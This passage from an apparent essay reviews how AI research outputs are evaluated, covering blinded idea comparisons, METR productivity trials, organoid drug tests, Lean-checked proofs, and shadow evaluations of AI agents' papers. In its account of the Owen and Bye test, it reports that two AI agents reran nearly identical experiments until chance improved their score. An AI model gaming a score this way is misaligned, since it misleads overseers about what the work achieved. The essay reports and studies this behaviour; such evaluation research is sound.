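*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) is the best-known blinded comparison of human and AI research ideas. It is still a good model for running such comparisons, though as a test of AI it is now mainly of historical interest. Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one idea each. A system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics, using the same instructions and template. A language model then rewrote all the ideas in one style, and Si checked that the human ideas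 had kept their content. In a small pilot, experts who tried to tell the rewritten human and AI ideas apart were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

Seventy-nine reviewers scored the ideas from 1 to 10. They gave the AI ideas 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility (6.34 against 6.61) and slightly higher overall (4.85 against 4.68), but neither difference was significant.

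Blinding made this comparison fair but did not make the reviewers accurate. Si and colleagues split the reviewers into halves and found 56% agreement between them on which ideas were among the best and worst, compared with 50% expected by chance. The human ideas were also not the writers' best. Most writers came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it at about the top 43% of their past ideas.

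In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each from the first study, 19 from humans and 24 from AI. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper, which new reviewers scored without knowing where the idea came from.

| Mean score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
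|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up with lower scores, though with only 43 projects the final differences were not significant when each project counted once. The first set of reviewers did not know which ideas came from AI and still overrated them, probably because a written proposal can hide problems that appear once someone tries it. Current models may produce much better ideas than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but human reviewers have not changed, so their high blinded ratings of an untested idea are still weak evidence that it will work.

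### Blinded studies in 2026

More recent studies show how hard it is to keep graders blind. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, collected one-page plans for eight research projects. For each project, a researcher who worked on the topic wrote one plan, and three chatbots from 2025 wrote the others. Four scientists who co-wrote the paper scored the 32 plans from 1 to 5 without seeing who had written them. The human plans averaged 3.52 and the AI plans 3.51.

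The scientists also guessed the source of each plan. They recognised 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones, even though all the plans used the same template and ChatGPT had corrected the grammar of the human ones. They suspected AI when a plan looked "too clean", cited nothing or had a timetable in round numbers. Citations, first-person phrasing and odd jargon such as "blobs" suggested a human. So the blinding was only partial, and bias could in principle have cancelled out a real difference in quality to produce the tied scores.

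Results also varied widely between projects, which the average does not show. The scientists preferred the human plan in five of the eight, and the AI plans did best where the human plan was thin. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the human plan's score and the AI plans' lead over it. Some of that correlation is arithmetic, because a low human score automatically increases the lead. Even so, blinding cannot make up for comparing the AI plans with a weak human plan.

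AI graders can score every plan without knowing the scientists involved, but they are a poor substitute for blinded people because they can recognise AI writing and may prefer it. When Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro scored the same 32 plans, they identified every source correctly and rated the AI plans almost a full point higher than the human ones. Asking for the score before the guess made no difference. Liu and colleagues call this a pro-AI bias, though nobody carried out the plans, so the AI graders could be right and the human ones wrong. There is other evidence of such a preference in the Chicago survey, where Bao and colleagues had two older models rate the novelty of AI hypotheses and of the surveyed authors' own. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the AI hypotheses 6.67 out of 9 and the authors' 4.36, and DeepSeek-R1 gave them 7.30 and 6.20.

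Even when both texts come from AI, the content can reveal which is which. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother et al., 2026) compared a Gemini model before and after training on simulated psychiatric interviews. Psychiatrists played the patients, and 15 other psychiatrists scored the transcripts without being told which version had conducted each interview. The trained version scored higher in 46 of 60 pairs (77%). But it took a median of 60 turns per interview, compared with 8 for the original, so anyone who read a few transcripts could have told the two versions apart and guessed which was new. Such guessing is unlikely to explain the whole result, since a bias as large as the one in trials with subjective outcomes would let one of two equal systems win only about 61% of pairs. A longer interview also collects more of the patient's history,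 which is a real advantage that blinding should not remove.

Even blinded experts can share preferences that developers can train a system to satisfy. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) asked materials scientists and physicists to choose between pairs of crystals, then used their choices to steer a model that designs new ones. A blinded rater preferred the steered model's crystals in 65% of decided comparisons, but they had the better numerical score for the relevant property in only 57%. Okabe and colleagues argue that the experts noticed something valuable that the score does not capture, and they may be right. But a system built around experts' preferences should do well with experts whether or not those preferences lead to better materials.

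An output can also rank high in a blinded comparison without being useful. In *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data*, Kim, Rahman and colleagues (2026) report that their system received the highest mean scores in a blinded expert evaluation. In a separate review, 12 clinicians gave lower ratings to the added clinical value of its findings and to their own confidence in acting on them.

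Insiders who know the source of an output sometimes rate it lower than blinded experts do. In *CrossTrace* (2026), which presents a dataset for training models to propose hypotheses, the author rated 30 of a model's outputs at an average of 3.20 out of 5. Three blinded experts then rated 15 items and gave consistently higher scores, including 3.84 for overall quality. Blinding may have had little to do with the difference, because the experts may simply have been more lenient than the author.

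### The missing label experiment

None of these studies isolates the effect of the label. To do that, researchers would have to show the same text to different scientists, telling some that a human wrote it and others that an AI did. No one seems to have published such an experiment with scientists grading research outputs. The Chicago survey comes closest, but all its hypotheses came from AI.

The experiment would be simple to run. Researchers would take a set of human and AI hypotheses, assign the labels at random and compute

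$$\text{label effect} = \text{mean score when labelled AI} - \text{mean score when labelled human}$$

Each text would appear under both labels, but no grader would see it twice, so differences in quality between texts would cancel out. Including texts from both sources would also show whether the label matters more for one source than the other. For example, graders might forgive a clumsy sentence from a human but take the same sentence from an AI as proof that it did not understand.

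The number of reviews needed is manageable. Novelty scores in the 2024 study of research ideas had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a label effect of half a point, researchers would need about 16 × 1.8² / 0.5², or roughly 200 reviews under each label. Si and colleagues collected 298 reviews in total, so the new study would be similar but somewhat larger. The researchers would have to deceive participants about some labels and tell them afterwards.

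Existing data could give a first impression of whether graders' beliefs about a plan's source affect their scores. Each of the 32 physics plans had four human graders, who often disagreed about its source. If those who believed a plan came from AI scored it lower than those who believed it came from a human, their belief might be the reason. But graders who dislike a plan may also conclude from its flaws that AI wrote it. Separating these explanations would require assigning the source labels at random.

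### How to blind an AI test

A blinded test needs other items to mix with the AI output, because hiding the system's name achieves nothing if every item comes from that system. Suitable items include answers from other models and from researchers who had the same question and background but did not know the result. The researchers should make a real effort, since hurried answers would make the AI output look better than it is.

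The items then have to look alike. A shared template and a word limit help. In the 2024 study, the AI ideas averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902, and changing the style did not remove the difference. Correcting the grammar is probably not enough, judging by how often the physicists guessed correctly. A more thorough approach is to have one language model rewrite every item, including the AI ones, and have someone other than the grader check that no claim has changed. The rewriting should keep specific numbers and relevant citations. They may suggest a human author, but they are also part of what makes a plan good, so removing them would leave part of its quality unmeasured.

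Items should appear in random order, and the grader should not know how many come from each source. One of the physicists guessed "AI" for a plan partly because they had "already selected two humans". Grading items from several questions together makes this kind of deduction harder.

The grader also needs to stay separate from the people who ran the system. In Kahan and colleagues' review, 71% of trials with independent assessors blinded them, compared with 24% of trials in which the patients' own carers or physicians did the assessing. A source author who typed the prompt and saw the answer is in the physician's position and cannot be blinded afterwards. Someone else has to run the system, save the outputs and keep the list of sources.

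*Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* (O'Keeffe, 2026) describes how recent trials try to keep assessors from learning which treatment group patients are in over months of contact. Some research teams put assessors and therapists in different places, or send assessors out of meetings before anyone discusses treatment. If an assessor learns a patient's group, the assessor records this and a colleague does the later assessments. In two trials, the teams could also mask a recorded interview and have a new assessor score it. An AI laboratory can do the same more easily, because its assessors read texts instead of talking to patients who might mention their therapist. However, of the 44 trials in the review that reported blinded assessors, only 27 explained how they kept them blind, so readers cannot assess the methods used in the other 17.

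### Checking whether the blinding worked

After the last score, the grader should guess the source of each item and give a reason. The proportion of correct guesses can be misleading if the sources are unequal in number. In the physics study, 24 of the 32 plans came from AI, so a grader who always answered "AI" would have been right 75% of the time. The scientists were right about 77% of the time, which makes them look as if they could hardly tell. A better measure is

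$$\text{leak} = P(\text{guess AI} \mid \text{AI wrote it}) - P(\text{guess AI} \mid \text{human wrote it})$$

The leak is 0 when the guesses are unrelated to the source, as when a grader always answers "AI", and 1 when they are always right. The physicists guessed "AI" for 79% of the AI plans and 28% of the human ones, so their leak was 0.51. The two strongest AI graders had a leak of 1.

Trial researchers disagree about how to interpret such guesses. As O'Keeffe explains, an assessor may guess that patients who recovered received the treatment because they expect it to work. If the treatment does work, those guesses will be right more often than chance even when the blinding was perfect. Similarly, a grader who thinks AI writes shallow plans will guess "AI" for every shallow plan. If the AI plans really are shallower, the leak will be above 0 even if their quality was the grader's only clue.

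The reasons help to tell these cases apart. "No citations and a round-number timetable" could be either a cue or a fault, but "it uses the same five headings as ChatGPT" is clearly a cue. Researchers can also ask a second group to guess the source without scoring anything, showing them only the opening sentences or a version with the scientific content removed. If this group can identify the source, the style reveals it and the items need rewriting again.

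### Recognising one's own idea

Hiding who wrote an output does not hide its content, and a source author who has worked on a hypothesis for years will recognise it in any style and under any label. Si and colleagues therefore made sure that the 24 reviewers who had also written ideas never reviewed their own. Source authors who grade attempts to reproduce their own finding cannot use this safeguard, because their task is to look for that finding.

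Blinding would therefore not remove the preference for familiar ideas in the Chicago survey. It is more useful when a source author compares several systems that have reached the same answer. The author's fondness for that answer then helps all the systems about equally, and hiding their names prevents the author from favouring one they have coached or one whose maker gave them early access. If only one system reaches the author's answer, only that system benefits from the author's attachment, even if its name is hidden.

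In the Imperial test, a colleague could have removed the names from the answers of Co-Scientist and the other systems and mixed in a few answers by phage biologists who did not know about the finding. Penadés would have spotted the tail hypothesis at once, but he would not have known whether it came from Google's system, an ordinary chatbot or a rival laboratory. He might have been less forgiving about the missing mechanism if he had thought a rival wrote it.

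## Outcomes measured without expert judgement

Clear criteria and blinding limit a grader's influence, but some tests hardly need a grader because a clock, a laboratory instrument or a computer program can measure the result. Anyone can then compare the expert's opinion with that result.

### Developers and the clock

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for the research organisation METR. The 16 developers were in much the same position as source authors. They worked on large software projects to which they had contributed for five years on average, and they chose the tasks themselves. For each of 246 tasks, such as fixing a bug, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When they could,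 they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The table compares the forecasts with that trial and a later one. Negative numbers mean that AI saved time, and brackets give 95% intervals.

| | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% |
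| Measured, early 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) |
| Measured, late 2025, returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) |
| Measured, late 2025, new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) |

In early 2025, a task that would have taken the developers 100 minutes without AI took them about 119 with it, but they believed it took about 80. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. But they misjudged the difference AI made, perhaps because they never saw the same task done both ways.

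Schwartz didn't see his physics calculation done both with and without Claude either. If his estimate of a tenfold speedup were too high by the same factor as the developers' estimate (119/80, or about 1.5), Claude would still have made him nearly seven times faster. But the developers' tasks took two hours on average, while Schwartz had to guess the length of a project lasting months, so his error could be much larger.

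The trial still involved some judgement. The developers reported their own working times and knew when they were using AI. But they thought AI was saving them time, so any bias in their reports should have made a slowdown look smaller. The researchers also had to choose how to analyse the data. A simple comparison of averages gave a slowdown of 34%, while the 19% figure adjusts for the AI tasks having been slightly harder.

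A second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and over 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report speedups instead of the earlier slowdown (last two rows of the table), but consider them unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. According to METR (2026), 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks for the same reason, and one avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Timing was also harder, because developers worked on other things while their AI agents were running. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of the data, estimates a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.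 If developers held back tasks of that kind, the trial missed some of AI's largest benefits, and more accurate timing of the remaining tasks would not correct for this.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the conflict of interest by giving everyone the same task, making a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. The outcome is the program's running time, so nobody has to grade the code. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because the pilot compares two models, it cannot show how much faster people work with either one than without AI.

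For that comparison, people still rely mostly on self-reports. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Respondents reported a smaller increase in the value of their work, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest value estimates of any subgroup, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial.

Measurements also help outsiders only if outsiders can see them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement about which is right.

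### Drugs in miniature livers

In biology, a laboratory test can measure whether an idea works without relying on expert judgement. Gary Peltz's group at Stanford tested Co-Scientist's ideas for treating liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in the liver. The researchers engineered human stem cells so that any cell producing collagen, a main component of scar tissue, would glow. They grew these into organoids, tiny pieces of liver-like tissue, then added a protein that causes scarring together with a drug that might prevent it. A microscope recorded the glow and the number of cells, which showed whether the drug reduced scarring and whether it was toxic.

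Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, tested three targets from Co-Scientist and two that Peltz had chosen from the literature. All five are proteins that help control which genes are active.

| Target | Chosen by | Did drugs against it reduce fibrosis? |
|---|---|---|
| HDAC | Co-Scientist | Yes (one drug) |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | Yes (all three drugs) |
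| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | No, and the drug was toxic |
| EZH2 | Peltz | No |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | No |

Peltz's choices were reasonable, and drugs against EZH2 had already reduced liver fibrosis in two mouse models. An expert who only read the two lists might well have preferred Peltz's.

The result is good evidence that Co-Scientist can suggest targets worth testing, but weak evidence that it chooses better than Peltz. If exactly two of the five targets work, a random choice of three would include both 30% of the time. Peltz may also have been at a disadvantage. Guan and colleagues write that he selected "two other" targets, so he may have passed over HDAC and BRD4 because Co-Scientist had already proposed them. Co-Scientist also had human help, since Gottweis and colleagues report that experts picked its three targets from a longer list of top-ranked hypotheses.

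The main text of Guan and colleagues' paper does not mention blinding. Blinding matters less here than when someone grades a hypothesis, because software measured the glow in more than 16,000 organoids. A count of the glowing cells and a stain for scar tissue also confirmed that the successful drugs worked. But people designed the image analysis and chose which features to include, and 12 employees of Alphabet, Google's parent company, helped analyse the data. Replacing the drugs' names with codes until the analysis was finished would have removed most of the remaining doubt with little extra work.

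Researchers also have to decide which measurement counts. The preprint *AI-assisted Drug Re-purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Inchai and colleagues, 2025) reports that organoids treated with vorinostat, the HDAC drug, resembled healthy ones in the microscope images. However, their gene activity resembled that of scarred organoids, as did the gene activity of organoids treated with the drug against SMARCA2/4, one of Peltz's two failures. The findings are compatible, because vorinostat seems to prevent scarring by turning cells into a different type, which does not necessarily restore the normal ones. Reduced scarring is a sensible main outcome for a fibrosis drug, but a laboratory should register this kind of choice in advance.

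### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians can now settle whether a proof is correct without trusting a grader if the proof is written in the programming language Lean. The author has to write out the definitions, the theorem and every step in code, and Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows from the ones before it. By contrast, when OpenAI published its First Proof submissions in February, it noted that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

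The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in October 2026 is a good example. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list. A typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every choice of values takes about 2ⁿ steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that no algorithm can do fundamentally better, meaning that for some constant *c* > 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

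OpenAI and Anthropic both posted refutations by their models on October 26. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, OpenAI's algorithm needs a number of steps that, apart from a much smaller factor, is

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

Dividing the exponent by *n* and ignoring constants gives log log *n* / √(log *n*), which can be compared with the *c* in 2^(cn). This ratio is about 0.66 when *n* is 2¹⁰⁰ and 0.13 when *n* is 2^10,000. It tends to zero, so it eventually drops below any positive *c*, and the hypothesis is false.

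Anyone who doubts OpenAI's proof can run the Lean version on their own computer. They also need to check that the Lean theorem matches the announced one, because Lean accepts any valid proof, even of the wrong theorem. Szeider made this check in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. The Lean theorem has a slightly weaker bound than the one in OpenAI's paper, but it still refutes ETH.

Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that "AI models, not a mechanical check" compared its Lean proof with the printed one. This is a reason for caution about the printed argument, but not about whether ETH is false, which depends only on the theorem Lean checked.

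Lean has weaknesses too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a bug in Lean's logic and recommends a few tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code. Those tests require skill, but an enthusiast and a sceptic who both run them should get the same answer, as they rarely do when they grade a hypothesis.

According to Xena, only about 45% of the 722 papers in OpenAI's large October release had any Lean code. OpenAI retracted three of the papers without any because of a sign error. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) explains that some facts about computing time are so obvious that nobody proves them on paper, yet very laborious to prove in Lean. The post's main example of a result without a Lean proof was out of date when the post appeared, because OpenAI had released one by then.

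A Lean proof also doesn't show how often the model fails. Willison (2026) notes in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI claimed to have solved each of ten problems for under $2,000 but did not disclose how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

### Claims that still need a judge

Lean can check that a proof is correct, but not that the theorem is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Live in the Future, Thomas Bloom, who runs a database of those problems, pointed out that the model had only found solutions that were already published. A literature search can prove that a result is old, but failing to find an earlier proof doesn't establish that none exists.

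Novelty also depends on what counts as the same idea. Guan and colleagues write that vorinostat "had not previously been considered" as a treatment for liver fibrosis, but they also cite an earlier study in which it reduced fibrosis in rodents. Whether Co-Scientist's suggestion was new depends on whether the rodent study counts as having already considered the idea, which cannot be determined from the organoid experiments.

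A result's importance depends on what someone wants from it. Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses (conditions), a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store an input large enough for the new method to help, so an engineer can ignore the refutation, but it matters to theorists because it removes the basis for many results that assumed ETH. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding. Impagliazzo and Paturi are two of the three experts working with OpenAI to verify and study the refutation. Their attachment to their own hypothesis could affect how important they think the refutation is, but it cannot change what Lean accepts.

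A problem's difficulty is especially hard to judge after it has been solved. Two researchers posted simpler refutations of ETH within days, and Cook (2026) reported another a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Such proofs can seem obvious in hindsight, although nobody had found one in 27 years.

Experts who agree that a proof is correct can still differ over how impressive it is. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reports that the mathematician Timothy Gowers would have accepted the paper for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". Bloom was less surprised once he learned that it was a disproof, and less still when he saw the construction. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Melanie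 Matchett Wood of Harvard suggests that mathematicians had made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. If so, the problem was hard partly because people were trying to prove the conjecture, and finding a counterexample was easier than 80 years without a solution would suggest.

The human contribution can be just as unclear. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down by predicting infinite speeds. Scientific American reports that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". But the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denies this. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the dispute as a test of whether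 researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. The Lean proof can't settle the dispute, because it would be the same whoever is right. Prompts, logs and dated messages could show how much the proof drew on the two mathematicians' work, but outsiders would have to get them from the parties to the dispute.

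## Original authors or independent judges

When no timing test, laboratory test or proof checker can settle whether an AI output is good, a person has to judge it. The people who know the question best are usually those who have already answered it, and they have a stake in how the AI's answer compares with theirs. Outsiders have less at stake, but they may miss things that take years of work on the question to learn.

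### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, chose the original authors as judges. In what they call a shadow evaluation, an AI agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result as if they were reviewing it for a conference. Those authors have spent months on the question, and their findings are not online for the agent to look up.

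The usual alternative is to send AI-written papers to conferences for blind review, but blind review is very noisy. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Kirgis and colleagues also mention similar work by Ahmed and colleagues, in which outside experts compared AI papers with published originals. Using outside experts removes the authors' stake but brings back the risk of contamination, because the originals are public.

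The team took its questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One is about chatbot personalities, which developers can change by adjusting a chatbot's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The question was whether traits such as cheerfulness correspond to separate adjustments that can be measured and combined. The other paper is about models that make predictions from tables, such as patient records. Their accuracy can drop unnoticed when new data differ from the examples they were given. The task was to design an alarm that goes off when this happens but not when the data change in harmless ways.

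Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a program that lets a model use tools and delegate work to other agents. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits, additional credits for experiments, and access to the open web. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the personality paper, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed the alarm paper.

| | Personality paper | Alarm paper |
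|---|---|---|
| Quality (1–4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (1–4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (1–4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (1–4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (1–6, where 4 is a borderline accept) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (1–5) | 4 | 5 |

Africa objected that the agent had apparently hand-picked its five main traits and had measured them in a nearly circular way. The agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, then counted how many words typical of that trait the model used. Nguyen called it "a huge leap" for the agent to conclude that no warning signal from inside the model could work after trying a few that failed. The alarm the agent recommended instead seemed to repeat published methods.

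Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable. The agents gave up on those hypotheses too early. The personality agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Neither agent used even half of its model credits. AI reviewers kept finding serious faults in the drafts, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of starting again.

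To find out whether OpenClaw had caused the failure, the team repeated the alarm task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days. It found a dataset with a real change in it, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial ones, but it also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. The repeat makes it less likely that one model or one program caused the failure. It doesn't test the graders, because the evaluation team judged this run.

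Cong Lu, who helped create the AI Scientist, still thinks a more tightly constrained system would have fixed some of the problems. He said so in a *Nature* news story, which 虎嗅网 published in Chinese as *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026). Lu now works for the company Recursive Superintelligence, so he also has a stake, opposite to that of the sceptics on the evaluation team.

### A later test without the authors

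Kirgis and colleagues plan to run more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. They couldn't test Fable 5 properly the first time because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a related test from October that used a measurement instead of the original authors' verdict. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the paper's gains on a generous reading, but 15% once the researchers allowed for slower training and counted only the part of the method that followed the rules.

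So the test still needed judges, whose decisions more than halved the score. By reading the transcripts, the researchers also discovered that both agents had rerun nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind in their runs. This is a point in favour of expert grading, because an agent can game a numerical score more easily than it can fool an expert who reads the whole paper.

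The newer GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but it had probably seen the original paper in training and partly reimplemented its method. A shadow evaluation has the same problem, so testing each new generation of models requires new unpublished papers and new authors willing to grade.

### Forecasts and prior beliefs

Before sharing any results, the team asked twelve collaborators to predict them. The median estimate was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept, and individual estimates ranged from 10% or less to 95%. The median was 60% for a more modest success, such as a good answer that the agent failed to turn into a good paper. Seven of the twelve expected a lack of creativity and judgement to be the main cause of any failure.

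Some of the collaborators' other forecasts were wrong. Nine of the 11 who answered expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix, but the agents solved nearly every technical problem themselves. Seven of the 11 expected selective reporting, but the team found none. These findings favour AI more than the collaborators expected, which makes them more convincing than the same findings from a team of enthusiasts.

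The diagnosis of poor creativity deserves more caution because most of the collaborators had predicted it. Some team members prefer other explanations, such as faulty reasoning or failing to let go of an early conclusion. The forecasts also exclude the core team, who designed the evaluation and interpreted the logs. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the study, that they want future core teams to include "adversarial collaborators", meaning people who expect the opposite result.

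### Could bias explain the scores?

The Imperial College researchers had reason to welcome a match with their own finding. In the shadow evaluations, the likely bias is against the AI, because the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way. They also co-wrote the evaluation. Stephan Rabanser, a core team member, co-wrote the original alarm paper and helped review the agents' papers. Africa had answered the forecast survey, so he graded an outcome he had tried to predict.

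The team replies that the papers were plainly bad. One way to check this is to sort the complaints by who could verify them:

| Complaint | Who could verify it |
|---|---|
| Both papers ran onto a tenth page, over the conference's limit of nine | Anyone |
| The alarm agent drew a general conclusion from a few failed attempts | Any scientist |
| Its recommended alarm repeats published methods | Anyone who reads the earlier papers |
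| The personality agent's traits and data were poorly chosen | A specialist |
| The personality agent's paper "misses the point of our paper" | Only a source author |

Critics of the design would worry about a complaint like the last one, but Africa marked it as a side comment he would leave out of a real review. Even without it, his complaints about the traits and data, and Nguyen's about the general conclusion, would get a paper rejected.

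Mahoney's reviewers judged the same study with either agreeable or disagreeable results, and their recommendations differed by 1.4 points on a scale from 0 to 6. Adding all 1.4 points to the shadow evaluations would raise the scores from 2 and 1 to 3.4 and 2.4, still short of a borderline accept. Source authors could be more biased than Mahoney's reviewers, but Africa gave the agent 3 out of 4 for originality, which would be surprising from someone determined to protect his own approach.

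The AI reviewers give some further support, because they raised many of the same faults and had no paper of their own to defend. But the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, so nobody knows whether it would have accepted a good one. Giving it the source authors' papers would be an easy test. Another AI reviewer did recommend accepting early drafts. AI reviewers have disagreed before, and having no stake in a paper doesn't make them accurate. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, had three older models score the same 253 papers from 1 to 6. GPT-5 gave an average of 2.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro an average of 4.2. On the 79 papers that a human expert also scored, Gemini's scores differed from the expert's by 2.7 points on average.

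Kirgis and colleagues also invite other experts to grade the papers. They published both reviews, but when the study came out in August, they were withholding the alarm agent's paper and detailed logs because the original was still unpublished. Outsiders could therefore check the score of 2 but not the alarm paper's score of 1.

The small sample is a bigger weakness than the graders' bias. If an agent succeeds on a proportion *p* of papers, it fails on two unrelated papers with probability (1 − *p*)². That probability is 25% when *p* is 50% and stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 78%, so the two rejections alone rule out very little. The detailed reviews and logs add a good deal of evidence, because they show that both agents failed badly and in similar ways. Together, the results are good evidence that Opus 4.8 could not reliably do this kind of research in mid-2026. They don't establish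 that it could never succeed, and they show little about later models.

### What the authors knew

An outsider could have seen from the alarm paper that the general conclusion did not follow. But Nguyen also confirmed from his own experience that the particular signals the agent had tried don't work, whereas an outsider would have had to trust the agent's experiments or repeat them. Similarly, only the source authors could report that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. This is useful, but authors in the Chicago survey also tended to rate ideas like their own as more likely to be true.

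The same knowledge may have disadvantaged the alarm agent. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the source authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. But the alarm question came with a page of background that listed four special features of these models and said that a detector that ignored them was "leaving signal on the table". The agent then tried signals based on such features, including some that Nguyen knew to be dead ends. The advice may still have been sound, since other uses of the same features could work. However, the instructions also required a method that depended on what is special about these models, so an honest finding that nothing special helps was almost bound to get a low grade. Someone without a stake in the answer might have noticed this problem when reading the instructions.

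Source authors can also mistake their own approach for the only good one. The post *can frontier models autocomplete safety research* describes a test in which seven models saw the main claim of a published AI safety paper and had to guess its other experiments. With up to 64 guesses each, the models together found all eight hidden experiments for one paper but only two of seven for another. The post notes that a paper follows only one of many possible approaches, so a model could propose a strong study and still miss the authors' experiments. Authors who graded proposals by similarity to their own work would mostly measure how predictable that work was.

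### Evidence from grant review

Agencies that fund research face the same choice between informed and impartial judges. Two large studies of grant review disagree about whether reviewers are more generous or harsher toward proposals close to their own work.

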